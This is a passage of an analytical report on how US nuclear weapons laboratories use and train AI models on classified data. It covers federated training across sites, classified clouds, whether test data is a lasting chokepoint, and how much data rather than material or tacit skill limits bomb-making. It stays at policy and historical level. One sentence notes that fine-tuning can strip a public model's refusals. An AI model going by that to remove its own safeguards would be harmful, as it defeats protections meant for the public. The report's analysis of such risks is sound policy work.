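The last step is retrieval, which leaves the language model's weights unchanged, and Ham notes that models are easy to swap. He does not name the models, so their owners are not public either. He also does not say whether the laboratory trained any of the smaller text-reading models on classified pages. A model that learned to read old handwriting or instrument plots from the archive might have classified content in its weights, even if the chat model had none.

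In March 2026 Ham listed a connection to the Venado supercomputer as "coming soon". It would let staff ask a large model running there about weapons records. He said the remaining difficulties included funding, hardware, the design of the classified network and hallucinations, which are confident statements by a model that have no basis in the documents. The links help with hallucinations only if users follow them.

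The permissions are harder to get right than the chat. Terrier depends on several data stewardship bodies at the laboratory to define the need-to-know groups, and those bodies need someone with authority over each document. For a new report, the authors can decide. But the group that wrote a report in 1962 may no longer exist, its work may have passed to two different divisions, and the job titles on the original distribution list may mean nothing today. Someone has to take over ownership of such a report and decide who can have access before the software can enforce that decision.

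If the group with access to a report is too wide, a cleared employee can read something the job does not require, but if it is too narrow, the report drops out of the search results and an engineer who needs it may never learn that it exists. Officials are much more likely to get into trouble for making the group too wide, so they will probably restrict documents when in doubt. The summaries need the same protection as the documents, and sometimes even a title reveals that a secret project exists.

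The problem goes beyond Los Alamos. *Before You Can Ask the Question, You Have to Own the Data*, Lee's report on a 2026 panel about AI and classified data at the Energy Department's laboratories, describes archives holding decades of files. People labelled some by hand, inconsistently and to standards that have since changed, and others have no labels. The laboratories have different guidance on what is classified and no common vocabulary. Lee works for a technology contractor that may profit from this kind of work, but the department's own plan to digitise the archive suggests that he is not exaggerating much.

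If a reviewer needs ten minutes to decide who may see a document, reviewing a million documents takes about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work for one person. Software can suggest labels, but Lee writes that each label needs an authoritative classification decision. The same work has to be done before training, and a wrong label is much harder to correct once the model has been trained.

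### Chandler

Chandler is an attempt by the three laboratories to train one language model on data they cannot easily share. Sandia leads the project, and NNSA's computing programme pays for it. The project aims to build large models for nuclear deterrence work and to shorten modernisation projects that now take more than a decade, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *ASC Federated Models*.

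The team uses federated training, which keeps each laboratory's data on site. A central server sends the same starting weights to each laboratory. Each laboratory trains its copy of the model on its own data, then sends back the updated weights. The server averages them into a single model and sends that out for the next round. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only the weights cross the connections between the sites. That does not settle whether somebody could recover data from the weights.

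The three laboratories' computing executives signed a memorandum of understanding that permits the exchange. According to Sandia Lab News, the memorandum combines their rules for managing data and transferring weights in one document. Without it, the laboratories might have had to negotiate each transfer separately.

### How the averaging works

Kotevska and colleagues trace the method to a 2017 paper by McMahan and others. Suppose three sites hold *n*₁, *n*₂ and *n*₃ training examples, *n* in total, and finish a round of local training with weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃. The new shared weights are

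*w* = (*n*₁/*n*)*w*₁ + (*n*₂/*n*)*w*₂ + (*n*₃/*n*)*w*₃

A site with twice as many examples has twice as much influence. The server does this calculation for every one of the model's billions of weights. Here is an invented example for one weight, which starts the round at 0.50 at all three sites:

| Site | Examples | Share of the total | Weight after local training | Share × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
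| A | 6,000 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| B | 3,000 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| C | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1.0 | | 0.57 |

All three sites start the next round at 0.57. A plain average, which ignores the number of examples, would be 0.63, because site C would count as much as site A.

Weighting by size imitates training on pooled data. If each site took a single training step using all its examples, it would end up at *w* − *η*∇*L*ₖ, where *L*ₖ is the model's average error on the data at site *k*. The weighted average of the three results is *w* − *η*∇*L*, where *L* is the average error over all the data, which is the same result as one step on the pooled data. In practice each site takes many steps between exchanges, and the three copies drift apart as each adapts to its own data. More frequent exchanges reduce the drift but take more time.

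The choice of formula affects weapons work because the laboratories' data is not evenly balanced, as Carlson (2026) notes in *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs*. Weighting by size gives the laboratory with the most text the most influence, and rare knowledge from a smaller collection may barely affect the model. A plain average gives the smaller collection, including its errors, more influence. The team has published its general method, but not how it weights the three laboratories.

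### Chandler's size and results

The team started with Llama 3 models, which Meta publishes for others to download, and trained them further. It used the versions with 1 billion, 8 billion and 70 billion weights, and later added Nemotron 3 Nano, which has 30 billion. All the training so far has used only text.

For the published tests the team used scientific papers that had appeared on a public website since January 2024. Llama's original training data ended in December 2023, so the papers were new to it. They came to about 2 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and the team split them evenly between the three sites. Carlson compared the training times with those for a single machine that had all the papers:

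| Model size | All papers, one machine | Sandia's third only | Three sites, federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 hours | 7 hours | 11 hours |
| 8 billion | 45 hours | 15 hours | 28 hours |
| 70 billion | 38 hours | 12 hours | Unfinished |

The largest model took less time than the middle one because it ran on 64 chips, while the smaller two ran on four. Federated training was 1.8 times faster than a single machine for the smallest model and 1.6 times faster for the middle one. Ideally, three sites sharing the work would be three times faster. Some of the shortfall comes from the time spent exchanging weights, and some from waiting for a turn on busy computers.

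Moving the weights was the first serious difficulty. The server needs several copies of the model in memory at once. Kotevska and colleagues put each copy of the 70-billion-weight model at about 130 gigabytes in 32-bit precision, as does Carlson. At four bytes per weight, a copy should take 280 gigabytes, so their figure seems to be for 16-bit precision. Either size is a heavy load for the shared computers that handled the exchange. The team worked with Nvidia and other software developers to compress the messages and stream them from files, and Carlson reports that memory is no longer the bottleneck.

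Keeping the sites synchronised is still a problem. The server and the laboratories must stay constantly connected even though they transmit only a small part of the time, and a lost connection can end a run. In August 2026 Carlson still saw barriers to widespread adoption at the laboratories.

There are no published scores for the model's answers. The team could use the public papers to compare a federated model with an ordinary one, but Carlson's slides give only the times. He reports that performance improved when the team added reinforcement learning, with a second language model judging the answers, but that training required many more resources. It isn't clear how much performance improved, or on what questions.

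The best public evidence that federated training produces a good model comes from a different project, which Kotevska and colleagues also describe. Four supercomputers outside the weapons programme fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on chemistry questions, with a different branch of chemistry at each site. Over eight rounds the error on test questions fell from 1.39 to 0.37, and the shared model did better than any model trained at a single site. This is encouraging for the weapons laboratories, which also specialise. But the project compared the shared model only with the single-site models, so it doesn't show how much worse a federated model is than one trained on all the data in one place.

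### Whether Chandler trained on classified data

In December 2025, Sandia Lab News described a prototype that protects each laboratory's "unique data" but did not state that any of the data was classified. In the same article, Hammond described classified training as a future need, which is consistent with the prototype being preparation for it.

By August 2026 the project had a second dataset, which Carlson calls "actual data from three labs". Sandia's first contribution was about 150 million tokens, roughly a fifth the size of its share of the public papers. Carlson doesn't state its classification.

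Kotevska and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the laboratories had moved the system to "larger classified machines including El Capitan" and then used it to train models on "proprietary data" from all three. They add in an appendix that nobody outside NNSA's facilities can reproduce "the classified portion".

The most likely explanation is that the laboratories trained at least one language model on classified data between the prototype and September 2026. A dataset of this size hardly needs one of the fastest computers in the world, and working on a classified machine is slow and inconvenient. This is not proof, because "proprietary" is not a classification level, a classified computer can also process unclassified data, and the team may have moved simply because El Capitan is much bigger. The laboratories have not published the model's size, the subjects it covers, how well it works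 or who uses it.

It is also unclear who owns the trained model. Meta made the original, three contractors run the laboratories that trained it, and the government pays the contractors. Lee reports that the 2026 panel discussed the same problem for any model trained on classified data from several laboratories. The panel thought the laboratory that supplied the data, the operator of the computers and the government office that paid could each have a claim. According to Lee, existing rules do not settle who controls such a model or what happens to it if the partnership changes. The memorandum between the laboratories lets them share model weights, but its full text isn't public.

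### The S/RD cloud

NNSA has also been building a cloud environment for classified work, which lets many sites share servers and software instead of each buying and maintaining its own.

NNSA began with a pilot called the "Genesis Demonstrator". AWS started work on the $10 million project in January 2026, as part of a $30 million contract that runs until 2027, according to FedScoop's *NNSA taps AWS for $10M Genesis Mission pilot*. An NNSA spokesperson said the aim was to "rapidly validate core AI concepts" in a classified cloud. Neither NNSA nor AWS said which concepts. The budget would cover a lot of ordinary use and some fine-tuning, but not training a leading language model from scratch.

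On 30 June NNSA (2026) announced its first agency-wide cloud for Secret/Restricted Data, the S/RD Enterprise Cloud, also with AWS. NNSA wants the laboratories and production plants to use it for product development, simulation and data analysis, and it will house the agency's first Genesis Mission projects. The agency did not name a model or training run, or explain how the new cloud relates to the classified cloud in the pilot that had started five months earlier.

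At an AWS event in Washington, Williams defended the reliance on a company. He compared AI to a river, with industry in the middle, where the current is fastest, and government agencies that build their own separate systems stuck near the bank. "The U.S. government can no longer set the pace", he said, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. He has a point about speed, given how long the installation on Venado took, but the agency will depend more on one supplier.

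The cloud could also make federated training less necessary. Chandler's designers assumed that the laboratories' data had to stay at three sites. If the laboratories put the same records into a common cloud, they could train one model on all of them, which would be technically simpler and would avoid the delays and drift of averaging separately trained models. But it would also bring together data that need-to-know rules keep apart. NNSA promises to maintain boundaries between users inside the cloud, but separating their files would not separate what a shared model has learned from them. Data above the Secret level would still need a different system.

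A training run there would also test the government's approval process. Before a computer system may handle classified data, an official must examine its risks and authorise it. Lee writes that the government designed this process without AI in mind, and that it has gaps when a model is repeatedly retrained on classified data. The official approves the system as it is at the time, but the next round of training changes the model. Lee worries that agencies will complete the paperwork without understanding the risk.

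### Use and training compared

Public evidence suggests that the laboratories use commercial models much more than they train models on classified data. Staff at all three have had access to o3 on a classified machine since August 2025, and the demand surprised the people who run the machine. The only public evidence of training a language model on classified data is a few phrases in one technical paper, which mentions no users or results. There is stronger evidence of training surrogate models on classified data, but most of these are much narrower than a language model.

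The public evidence probably understates the amount of training, because commercial deployments are easier to publicise. OpenAI and AWS like to announce their government customers, and a laboratory can describe a commercial model on its computers without revealing anything about weapons. A classified training run has no company to publicise it, and reviewers must clear anything published about it. The nine months between the Chandler prototype and the first mention of classified machines may reflect that review as much as the pace of the work.

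The balance could also change quickly. Carlson writes that the team is adapting its federated system to train large models of physics equations for the Genesis Mission. Such models could learn from simulation output, which avoids the delay of digitising old paper records.

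## The case that classified data is the one lasting data chokepoint

Training an AI model takes computing power, algorithms and data. Chips are for sale and researchers publish many of their algorithms, so some people who worry about dangerous models would rather control the data. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that controlling data may be one of the most effective ways to limit the spread of dangerous biological models. This works if the data is a chokepoint, meaning that a dangerous capability requires it and the few who have it can keep it from others.

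The nuclear archive looks like a good candidate for a lasting data chokepoint, but this can mean two things. The barrier claim is that secrecy keeps weapons knowledge out of public models, because an AI company cannot train on records it doesn't have. This can be true even if several governments have archives, as long as they all keep them secret. The monopoly claim is that only the states with the data will be able to build AI that designs advanced weapons. This claim is false if a rival has enough data of its own.

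No author appears to have argued that classified nuclear data is the only lasting chokepoint, but different people hold parts of that thesis. The Deccan Herald column *Just the threat of US nuclear testing is bad enough* comes closest to claiming that the United States has a monopoly on the data. The columnist writes that the country has the most data on the physics of fission and can feed it into advanced algorithms to design warheads that need no testing. CSIS argues more broadly that data others cannot match, such as the national laboratories' scientific data, is becoming more valuable because AI companies are running out of good text to collect from the internet. Much of the laboratories' data is not about weapons. The best support for the claim that classified nuclear data is a barrier is legal. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* argues that the Atomic Energy Act authorizes the federal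 government to restrict the communication of nuclear data, and that the restrictions may well apply to AI models.

### Five tests of a lasting chokepoint

The table compares nuclear test data with two other kinds of data that could help a model do harm. Software-exploit data consists of records of flaws in computer programs and the code that takes advantage of them.

| Test | Nuclear test data | Published biological data | Public software-exploit data |
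|---|---|---|---|
| Do only a few hold it? | Yes, eight governments | No | No |
| Does the dangerous capability need it? | Probably, for advanced weapons | Partly | Only partly |
| Is it hard to regenerate? | Yes, very | Sometimes | No |
| Can a government legally withhold it? | Yes, from the moment it exists | Not in practice | Rarely |
| Has little of it leaked? | Some has leaked | No, it is public | No, it is public |

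The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists eight states that have carried out nuclear tests, so few governments have test data of their own. By contrast, anyone can download the genomes of thousands of viruses, and security researchers routinely publish software flaws so that users can protect themselves. Biological data that does not exist yet would be easier to control. Most of the riskiest new data comes from the United States, according to the podcast description *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*.

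Biology offers better public evidence than nuclear weapons on whether models need sensitive data to perform well. The developers of ESM3, a model that generates proteins, left viral proteins out of its training data, and it did noticeably worse on tests about viruses. Evo 2, a model of genomes, did poorly on human viruses after its developers left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. But Bloomfield and colleagues concede that some models can predict from genetic sequences alone how well viruses reproduce, without the laboratory measurements that their proposal treats as most dangerous.

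Nobody has published a similar comparison of weapons models trained with and without the archive. The Department of Energy's *AI National Defense Strategy* (2024) calls rich, curated datasets critical to machine learning in its weapons simulation programme, but the department was also seeking investment in the systems that would hold them. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment offers some indirect support in *Trump Has an Out on Nuclear Testing. He Should Take It* (2025), where he writes that the United States could design new warheads from its old tests. Whether building a simple bomb requires the data is a separate dispute.

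A model can learn to attack software from published exploits, but it can also practise on a program run locally, where it gets immediate feedback on whether an attack works. This makes the data easy to regenerate. Biological measurements require skilled staff and equipment, but laboratories in many countries have both.

Restricted Data law applies no matter who produces the information. American biosafety rules mostly don't reach that far, because the National Institutes of Health (NIH) can impose its guidelines only on institutions that take its grants. A government can classify software flaws that its own agencies discover, but it generally has no power over flaws that independent researchers find.

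**Leakage.** Nuclear data does worst on this criterion. A CSIS article on nuclear secrecy examines six breaches over three decades, involving laboratory and military employees, private citizens and a president. In the November 2025 email to NNSA staff, Williams wrote that "past actions by NNSA-affiliated personnel" had undermined national leaders' confidence that the agency could protect information, according to Salem. Spies had done more serious damage decades earlier. But a few stolen documents are very different from a training dataset, and nobody has shown that most of the test record is outside government hands.

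A barrier that depends on secrecy has to survive every year, in every country that holds the data. Suppose each of the eight governments had a 1% chance per year of a leak large enough to end up in public training data. The chance of at least one such leak in 20 years would be

1 − 0.99^(8 × 20) ≈ 80%

If the yearly chance were 0.1%, the result would be about 15%. These probabilities are invented, but they show why a good record so far is weak evidence that the barrier will last.

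### Why an outsider cannot repeat the tests

The strongest argument for the barrier is that test data would be expensive to regenerate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Introducing Certification of Technical Necessity for Resumption of Nuclear Explosive Testing* cites a 2003 Sandia study that put the cost of one underground test at $76–84 million, equivalent to $132–146 million today. At that price, 45 tests would cost about $6–6.6 billion and 1,030 tests would cost $136–150 billion, assuming the tester already had the weapons, the nuclear material and a site.

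A rich government could afford that, but it would struggle to do it unnoticed or without political consequences. The Arms Control Association counts only six explosive nuclear tests after 1998, all by North Korea between 2006 and 2017. The amount of text and images on the internet has grown enormously since 1998.

Very small tests are less visible. Acton explains that a test can release as little energy as a fraction of an ounce of TNT. Other countries may detect the activity but be unable to tell whether it caused a nuclear chain reaction, because subcritical experiments use similar or identical equipment. A state can also weaken the seismic waves from a larger device by exploding it inside a big underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, reports that the chemical explosion in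 Nevada on 30 September 2026 imitated this technique, which China is alleged to be using. According to Türkiye Gazetesi, the cavity was about 300 metres underground.

The smallest tests are the easiest to hide but reveal the least about a complete weapon. According to the Hoover Institution, the US National Academies concluded in 2012 that such tests could help Russia maintain its stockpile but were unlikely to enable new strategic capabilities beyond its existing test experience. Acton adds that the same study identified no way for China to use them to modernise its forces. A country that had never tested would have even less to compare the results with. It could learn more from decoupled tests, but it would have to dig a huge cavity and build a working device for each one.

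Nuclear weapons data is also easier to control because it was restricted early. Congress passed the first atomic secrecy law in 1946, long before AI companies began collecting text from the internet, so most of the classified archive was never online for them to copy. Biologists built their databases to share data, so anyone who wants to restrict that data now has to deal with the copies that already exist.

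Evo 2's developers left viral genomes out of its training data, but other researchers downloaded genomes of human viruses and fine-tuned the model on them. It got better at predicting unfamiliar human viruses and at identifying variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity. Leaving data out of a public model gives little protection if users can download the data and put it back, but they cannot download the nuclear archive. Fine-tuning can also remove a public model's refusals and bring out whatever it has learned, a risk that *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes for information about pandemic agents. It cannot bring out nuclear test results that were never in the model's training data.

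Withholding nuclear test data also does little harm to public AI developers. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) warns that the main way to remove harmful biological capabilities is to exclude large amounts of data, even though the best models use all the data available. A model without viral data may be less useful for making vaccines. By contrast, few customers need instrument readings from a 1960s weapon test.

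### Rivals with their own archives

The monopoly claim has to contend with seven other testing states. These are the Arms Control Association's figures:

| State | Explosive tests | Last test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | 1992 |
| Soviet Union/Russia | 715 | 1990 |
| France | 210 | 1996 |
| United Kingdom | 45 | 1991 |
| China | 45 | 1996 |
| North Korea | 6 | 2017 |
| India | 3 | 1998 |
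| Pakistan | 2 | 1998 |

The US total rises to 1,054, the figure the Congressional Research Service uses, if it includes 24 joint tests with Britain. The Week's *Should the US resume nuclear testing?* lists 47 tests for China. The tally counts each group of devices that India or Pakistan set off at once as a single test. It leaves out a suspected test in 1979, which independent experts think Israel probably conducted with South African help.

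The United States conducted about half of the world's known nuclear tests, and it probably got more data from each one. In Stanford FSI's *Don’t Resume Nuclear Testing*, a former American diplomat recalls visiting a Soviet test site in 1988, where the shaft for the next explosion was about three feet across. An American colleague told him that US shafts were typically nine to 11 feet across, which left more room for instruments above the weapon. Shafts that wide have nine to 13 times the area of the Soviet one, although a wider shaft does not guarantee better measurements. The Federation of American Scientists also writes that far fewer Russian and Chinese tests had advanced instruments.

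More tests also bring diminishing returns, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China Has the Most to Gain from New Nuclear Tests* points out. If scientists measure the same quantity *n* times with independent random errors, the error of the average is proportional to 1/√*n*. With 23 times as many measurements (1,030 instead of 45), the error is only about 4.8 times smaller. One more measurement reduces the error by 1.1% after 45 measurements and by 0.05% after 1,030. Nuclear tests are not repeat measurements of one thing, so this model is only a rough guide, but it suggests that China's disadvantage is smaller than the test counts imply.

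Russia therefore seems to have enough data to train its own weapons models, even if it lacks computing power. According to the Deccan Herald column, China has at least as much computing power as the United States but only a small test record, so it has less data to check its simulations against. The archive gives the United States a lead over both countries, probably a larger one over China, but that lead is a much weaker advantage than a monopoly would be.

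Arms control experts mostly use this lead as an argument against new tests. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, wrote in an article republished by Vandenbroeck that renewed testing would probably help US adversaries more than the United States. Acton expects that a full-scale American test would lead Russia, China and North Korea to test too, followed by India and Pakistan. If he is right, ending the testing moratorium, as President Trump has threatened to do, would make test data less scarce. NNSA would have new data to train on, but China would also gain data, which it needs more than the United States does.

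The restriction is much tighter for everyone else. A state that has never tested a weapon has no record to train on, and neither does a terrorist group or a private AI company. Pakistan and North Korea are closer to that position than to Russia's, because their few tests covered few designs and conditions. The chokepoint therefore hinders newcomers more than the major nuclear powers, but Williams most wants it to help in a "capabilities race" with Russia and China.

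### Proposals that borrow from nuclear secrecy

The leading proposals for restricting biological data draw on medicine, although nuclear secrecy looks like a natural precedent. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Jassi Pannu, Doni Bloomfield and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) proposes restricting access to a narrow set of pathogen data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) compares the approach with the protection of sensitive health records.

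Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues sort data into five levels. The lowest level, which would include the vast majority of data, is unrestricted. The highest covers measurements of changes that make a likely pandemic virus spread more easily, cause worse disease or escape immunity. For the most dangerous levels, researchers would send their code to a secure computing environment and take out only approved results. The environment would also block the export of weights trained on high-hazard data. An enclave works much like this, though the paper never cites nuclear secrecy.

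Bloomfield and colleagues want clear technical categories, decisions within a guaranteed time and appeals to a neutral body. They would restrict only newly created data and lift the restrictions during a serious outbreak. The born-secret doctrine instead treats information as secret by default. That approach would be hard to apply to biology, since hospitals and vaccine makers around the world need much of the same data.

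The proposals that do take nuclear secrecy as their model mostly concern AI research itself. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) suggests that the Atomic Energy Act offers a precedent for classifying sensitive AI research, even when private researchers produce it. The paper mentions that American scientists withheld a wartime finding that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists might have run their programme differently had they known, but they could also have made the measurement themselves. The secret could last only until someone repeated the work properly, and a record of a thousand nuclear explosions is much harder to repeat.

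*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also uses nuclear information security as an example, but it applies that example to model weights and research ideas. Of these two protections, only guarding the weights keeps the finished capability of a public model trained on public data away from others. A chokepoint on data would act earlier, by preventing the developer from making such a model in the first place.

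### Other classified data

Governments also hold secret data on chemical and biological threats, including how dangerous agents behave and how well protective equipment works. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) advised the Department of Energy on biosecurity for an earlier plan to train scientific models on the department's classified and unclassified data. Few parties hold such data, and governments have legal power over it. But it is usually easier to regenerate than nuclear weapons data, because a laboratory can repeat many of the experiments without an explosion that other countries can detect.

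Results from Cold War chemical and biological weapons programmes may be an exception. Governments ran large outdoor trials that they could not openly repeat today, because treaties ban these weapons. Any surviving records may be as irreplaceable as some nuclear test data. But restricting them would prevent a dangerous capability only if a model could not learn enough from public science and new laboratory work.

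Signals intelligence, which includes intercepted communications and radar signals, is also scarce. An outsider would need satellites, listening stations or access to cables to collect as much as a state does. The Pentagon already plans to let companies train models on classified surveillance reports and battlefield assessments inside accredited data centres, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. But military units move, officials change phones and armies replace their radars, so much of this data loses value quickly, whereas the physics in a 1962 nuclear test report is still correct. A state can keep its advantage in signals intelligence only by collecting more.

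Large biological datasets could also become national assets. A War on the Rocks article cites a US government commission's prediction that whoever has the best and most secure biological data will lead in biotechnology. In that case, China could be the one withholding data. But the commission is concerned with industrial and scientific power, and a large dataset can be valuable without being necessary for a weapon.

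Nuclear test data is the strongest candidate of these for a lasting chokepoint, because its subject does not change and the tests are unusually hard to repeat. The evidence does not show that it is the only one, because governments do not publish lists of their most valuable secrets and nobody outside them can rule out another dataset with the same properties.

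## The case that the data is not what stops a bomb

Withholding data can prevent a weapon only if somebody needs that data to build it. Many specialists doubt that anyone does, at least for a first bomb. The basic physics is more than 80 years old, and several countries have built nuclear weapons without American test records. Every country that has built one first had to obtain weapons-usable uranium or plutonium, which is very hard to produce.

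Some of the scepticism is about AI in particular. *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* (Gault, 2025), a WIRED article, describes a filter that Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, built to catch dangerous nuclear questions. One critic in the article, Heidy Khlaaf, who is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and has a background in nuclear safety, argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the filter is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

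Khlaaf's argument supports secrecy, because it rests on the assumption that the dangerous knowledge is in the classified data. Scholars who study how nuclear weapons spread tend to be sceptical for a different reason. They point out that much of the written knowledge got out long ago, and that countries with it still struggled to acquire the materials and skills.

### Uranium and plutonium

In April 1943, the physicist Robert Serber gave a series of lectures to the first recruits at Los Alamos. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, the idea of an atomic bomb was essentially complete by then. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory. Wigner thought the only difficulty in making a bomb was producing the plutonium.

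Nobody can mine uranium or plutonium in a form usable in a bomb. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope (a variety of the element) that a bomb needs. An enrichment plant has to raise that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in long chains of centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside a nuclear reactor, and a reprocessing plant must then separate it chemically from highly radioactive spent fuel. Both routes take large buildings, specialised equipment and years of work.

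At the peak of the wartime project, 45,000 people were building the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State, while the technical staff at Los Alamos grew to about 3,000. MacKenzie writes that making fissile material has typically dwarfed weapons design in cost, staff and visibility. A government that got a perfect design from a chatbot would still have to make the material.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, checks that states do not divert civilian material to weapons. The agency says that in 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states and made more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites. It aims to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium within one month. A significant quantity is roughly the amount at which the agency can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb.

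The agency does not always meet that goal. In July 2025 it reminded Iran that a check on the country's declared stock was overdue (IAEA, 2025), and it has since described the conflict there as having a "detrimental effect" on safeguards (IAEA, 2026). Secret plants are even harder to check. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* explains that the agency can credibly rule out undeclared activities only in states that have accepted an additional protocol on top of the standard agreement.

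### North Korea

North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2009, but the agency can still follow much of what the country builds. In 2026 it identified a second enrichment plant at the Yongbyon nuclear complex by comparing state media photographs of a visit by Kim Jong Un with satellite images of the building under construction, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*. The plant could hold up to 28 cascades, which are groups of linked centrifuges. Between mid-September and late October, North Korea also built the outer structure of an extension to its older Yongbyon plant, according to Arab News' *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026).

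Detection has not stopped North Korea from building nuclear weapons. In April 2026, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, put the arsenal at a few dozen warheads, according to The Straits Times' *UN watchdog says North Korea is boosting nuclear weapons capacity*. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that the country may have about 60 warheads and enough material for at least 30 more, DW reported. Because the material is hard to make, other governments get time and warning, but they still have to find a way to use them.

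North Korea had nuclear weapons long before chatbots existed, and there is no public sign that it had American test records. Its own tests gave it data, but other countries detected them. A government that wanted to avoid that attention would have more use for another country's data.

### Skills that nobody wrote down

Wigner was wrong to think the bomb would be easy. The first plan for Los Alamos, in late 1942, had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. The laboratory grew to 3,000 technical staff in less than three years, largely because practical problems were much harder than the physicists had expected.

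MacKenzie and Spinardi argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that weapons work depends on tacit knowledge, which exists in people rather than in words, equations or diagrams. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they compare it to riding a bicycle, which most people can do but few could explain.

The two sociologists also interviewed American weapons designers. One had tried to write a classified textbook on weapons design and given up. Others said that a new designer with a good background in physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. The designers estimated that the country had only 50 to 70 experienced designers in the late 1980s.

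Livermore's early years were a rough experiment in how much documents can help a weapons laboratory. When it opened in 1952, staff with the right clearances could read what Los Alamos had written down, but few of them had worked on designing a weapon. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, failed, and it had no successful test until March 1955. The experiment was imperfect because Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos.

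Some evidence also goes against the theory. MacKenzie acknowledges that other countries' first tests all seem to have worked, even though most of those countries had little or no contact with experienced designers. Some of the Americans he interviewed also had a reason to stress their own judgment, because they were arguing against a ban on nuclear testing. But colleagues who supported a ban did not deny that judgment was important.

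In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis expects a programme that lacks tacit knowledge to fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but not to stop.

### What the archive leaves out

If weapons skill is largely tacit, AI models trained on the archive may learn less than the laboratories hope, because the reports lack whatever designers could not write down. The test data is also hard to interpret. One designer told MacKenzie that most of it shows the combined result of everything that happened over a short time, so several calculations may fit the same measurements. A model trained on those measurements would have the same difficulty identifying the right one. Gusterson (2005) lists interpreting test data from the 1950s and 1960s among the challenges facing today's weapons scientists.

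On the other hand, a model can sometimes learn a skill from examples even if nobody can state the rule. In the late 1980s, production plants sent Livermore reports on parts with nicks and scratches, and designers judged whether the damage mattered. They handled about 150–200 such requests a month for each weapon system. At that rate, ten years of requests for one system would come to 18,000–24,000 judgments, each linking a defect to an expert's decision. If the records survive, a model could learn to imitate the experts. Teaching the model whether the experts were right would be much harder, because the laboratory could explode very few of those weapons to check.

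Machines can also take over skills that individuals used to supply. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory needed a technician with "golden hands", but now it can buy a machine that does the work. Weapons programmes have found it harder to replace skill with purchased equipment. According to MacKenzie, Iraq bought advanced equipment abroad and obtained computer programs relevant to weapons before the 1991 Gulf War, but a lack of skilled staff held back both its enrichment and its weapon design.

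### How much leaks helped

Several countries have obtained secret design information, so there is some record of how much it helped. The best-documented case is Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos. In June 1945 he gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb the United States was about to test. The Soviet Union then took four years to produce a copy, slightly longer than the original project. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, recalled that his team had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. But the documents gave the team the confidence to try fewer approaches at once.

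Britain had experienced people as well as information. More than 20 British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and after the war they helped write a manual from memory. Fuchs was among the most useful contributors. Planners in 1944 imagined an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff. By 1952 the programme had over 5,000 non-industrial staff, including more than 1,000 working on weapons.

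MacKenzie gives these approximate dates:

| State | Work began | First atomic test | First hydrogen bomb test | Began by copying a known design? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 1952 | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 1953 | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 1957 | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 1968 | No |
| China | 1955 | 1964 | 1967 | No |

France reached its first test as quickly as Britain, apparently without copying anything, while China took nine years. But these timelines are a poor measure of how much the secrets helped, because every country also had to produce its own fissile material. The Soviet Union, for example, may have been waiting for plutonium more than for a design.

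Pakistan is a better case for separating a lack of skill from a shortage of material. US officials said that China had given it a proven bomb design, and news reports that Dennis cites say that China also supplied enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. Even so, Pakistan needed several years to master the design. Dennis thinks the gift had a "minimal effect" on its speed. If the reports are right, a shortage of material cannot fully explain the delay, so a lack of skill is a more likely cause.

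A. Q. Khan, a central figure in Pakistan's programme, later promised Libya a complete system for producing nuclear weapons. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used it, and the full system does not appear to have arrived.

All these cases involve designs or equipment. A leak of simulation codes or a large dataset might help a weapons program more. The United States feared such a leak in the case of Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist whom prosecutors charged in 1999 with mishandling weapons codes. They later dropped all but one charge and never showed that another country had received the codes.

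### Crude and advanced weapons

The sceptics' evidence is mostly about how a country gets its first bomb. Secret data could still help a lot with later advances, such as a warhead small enough for a missile or a design that uses less material.

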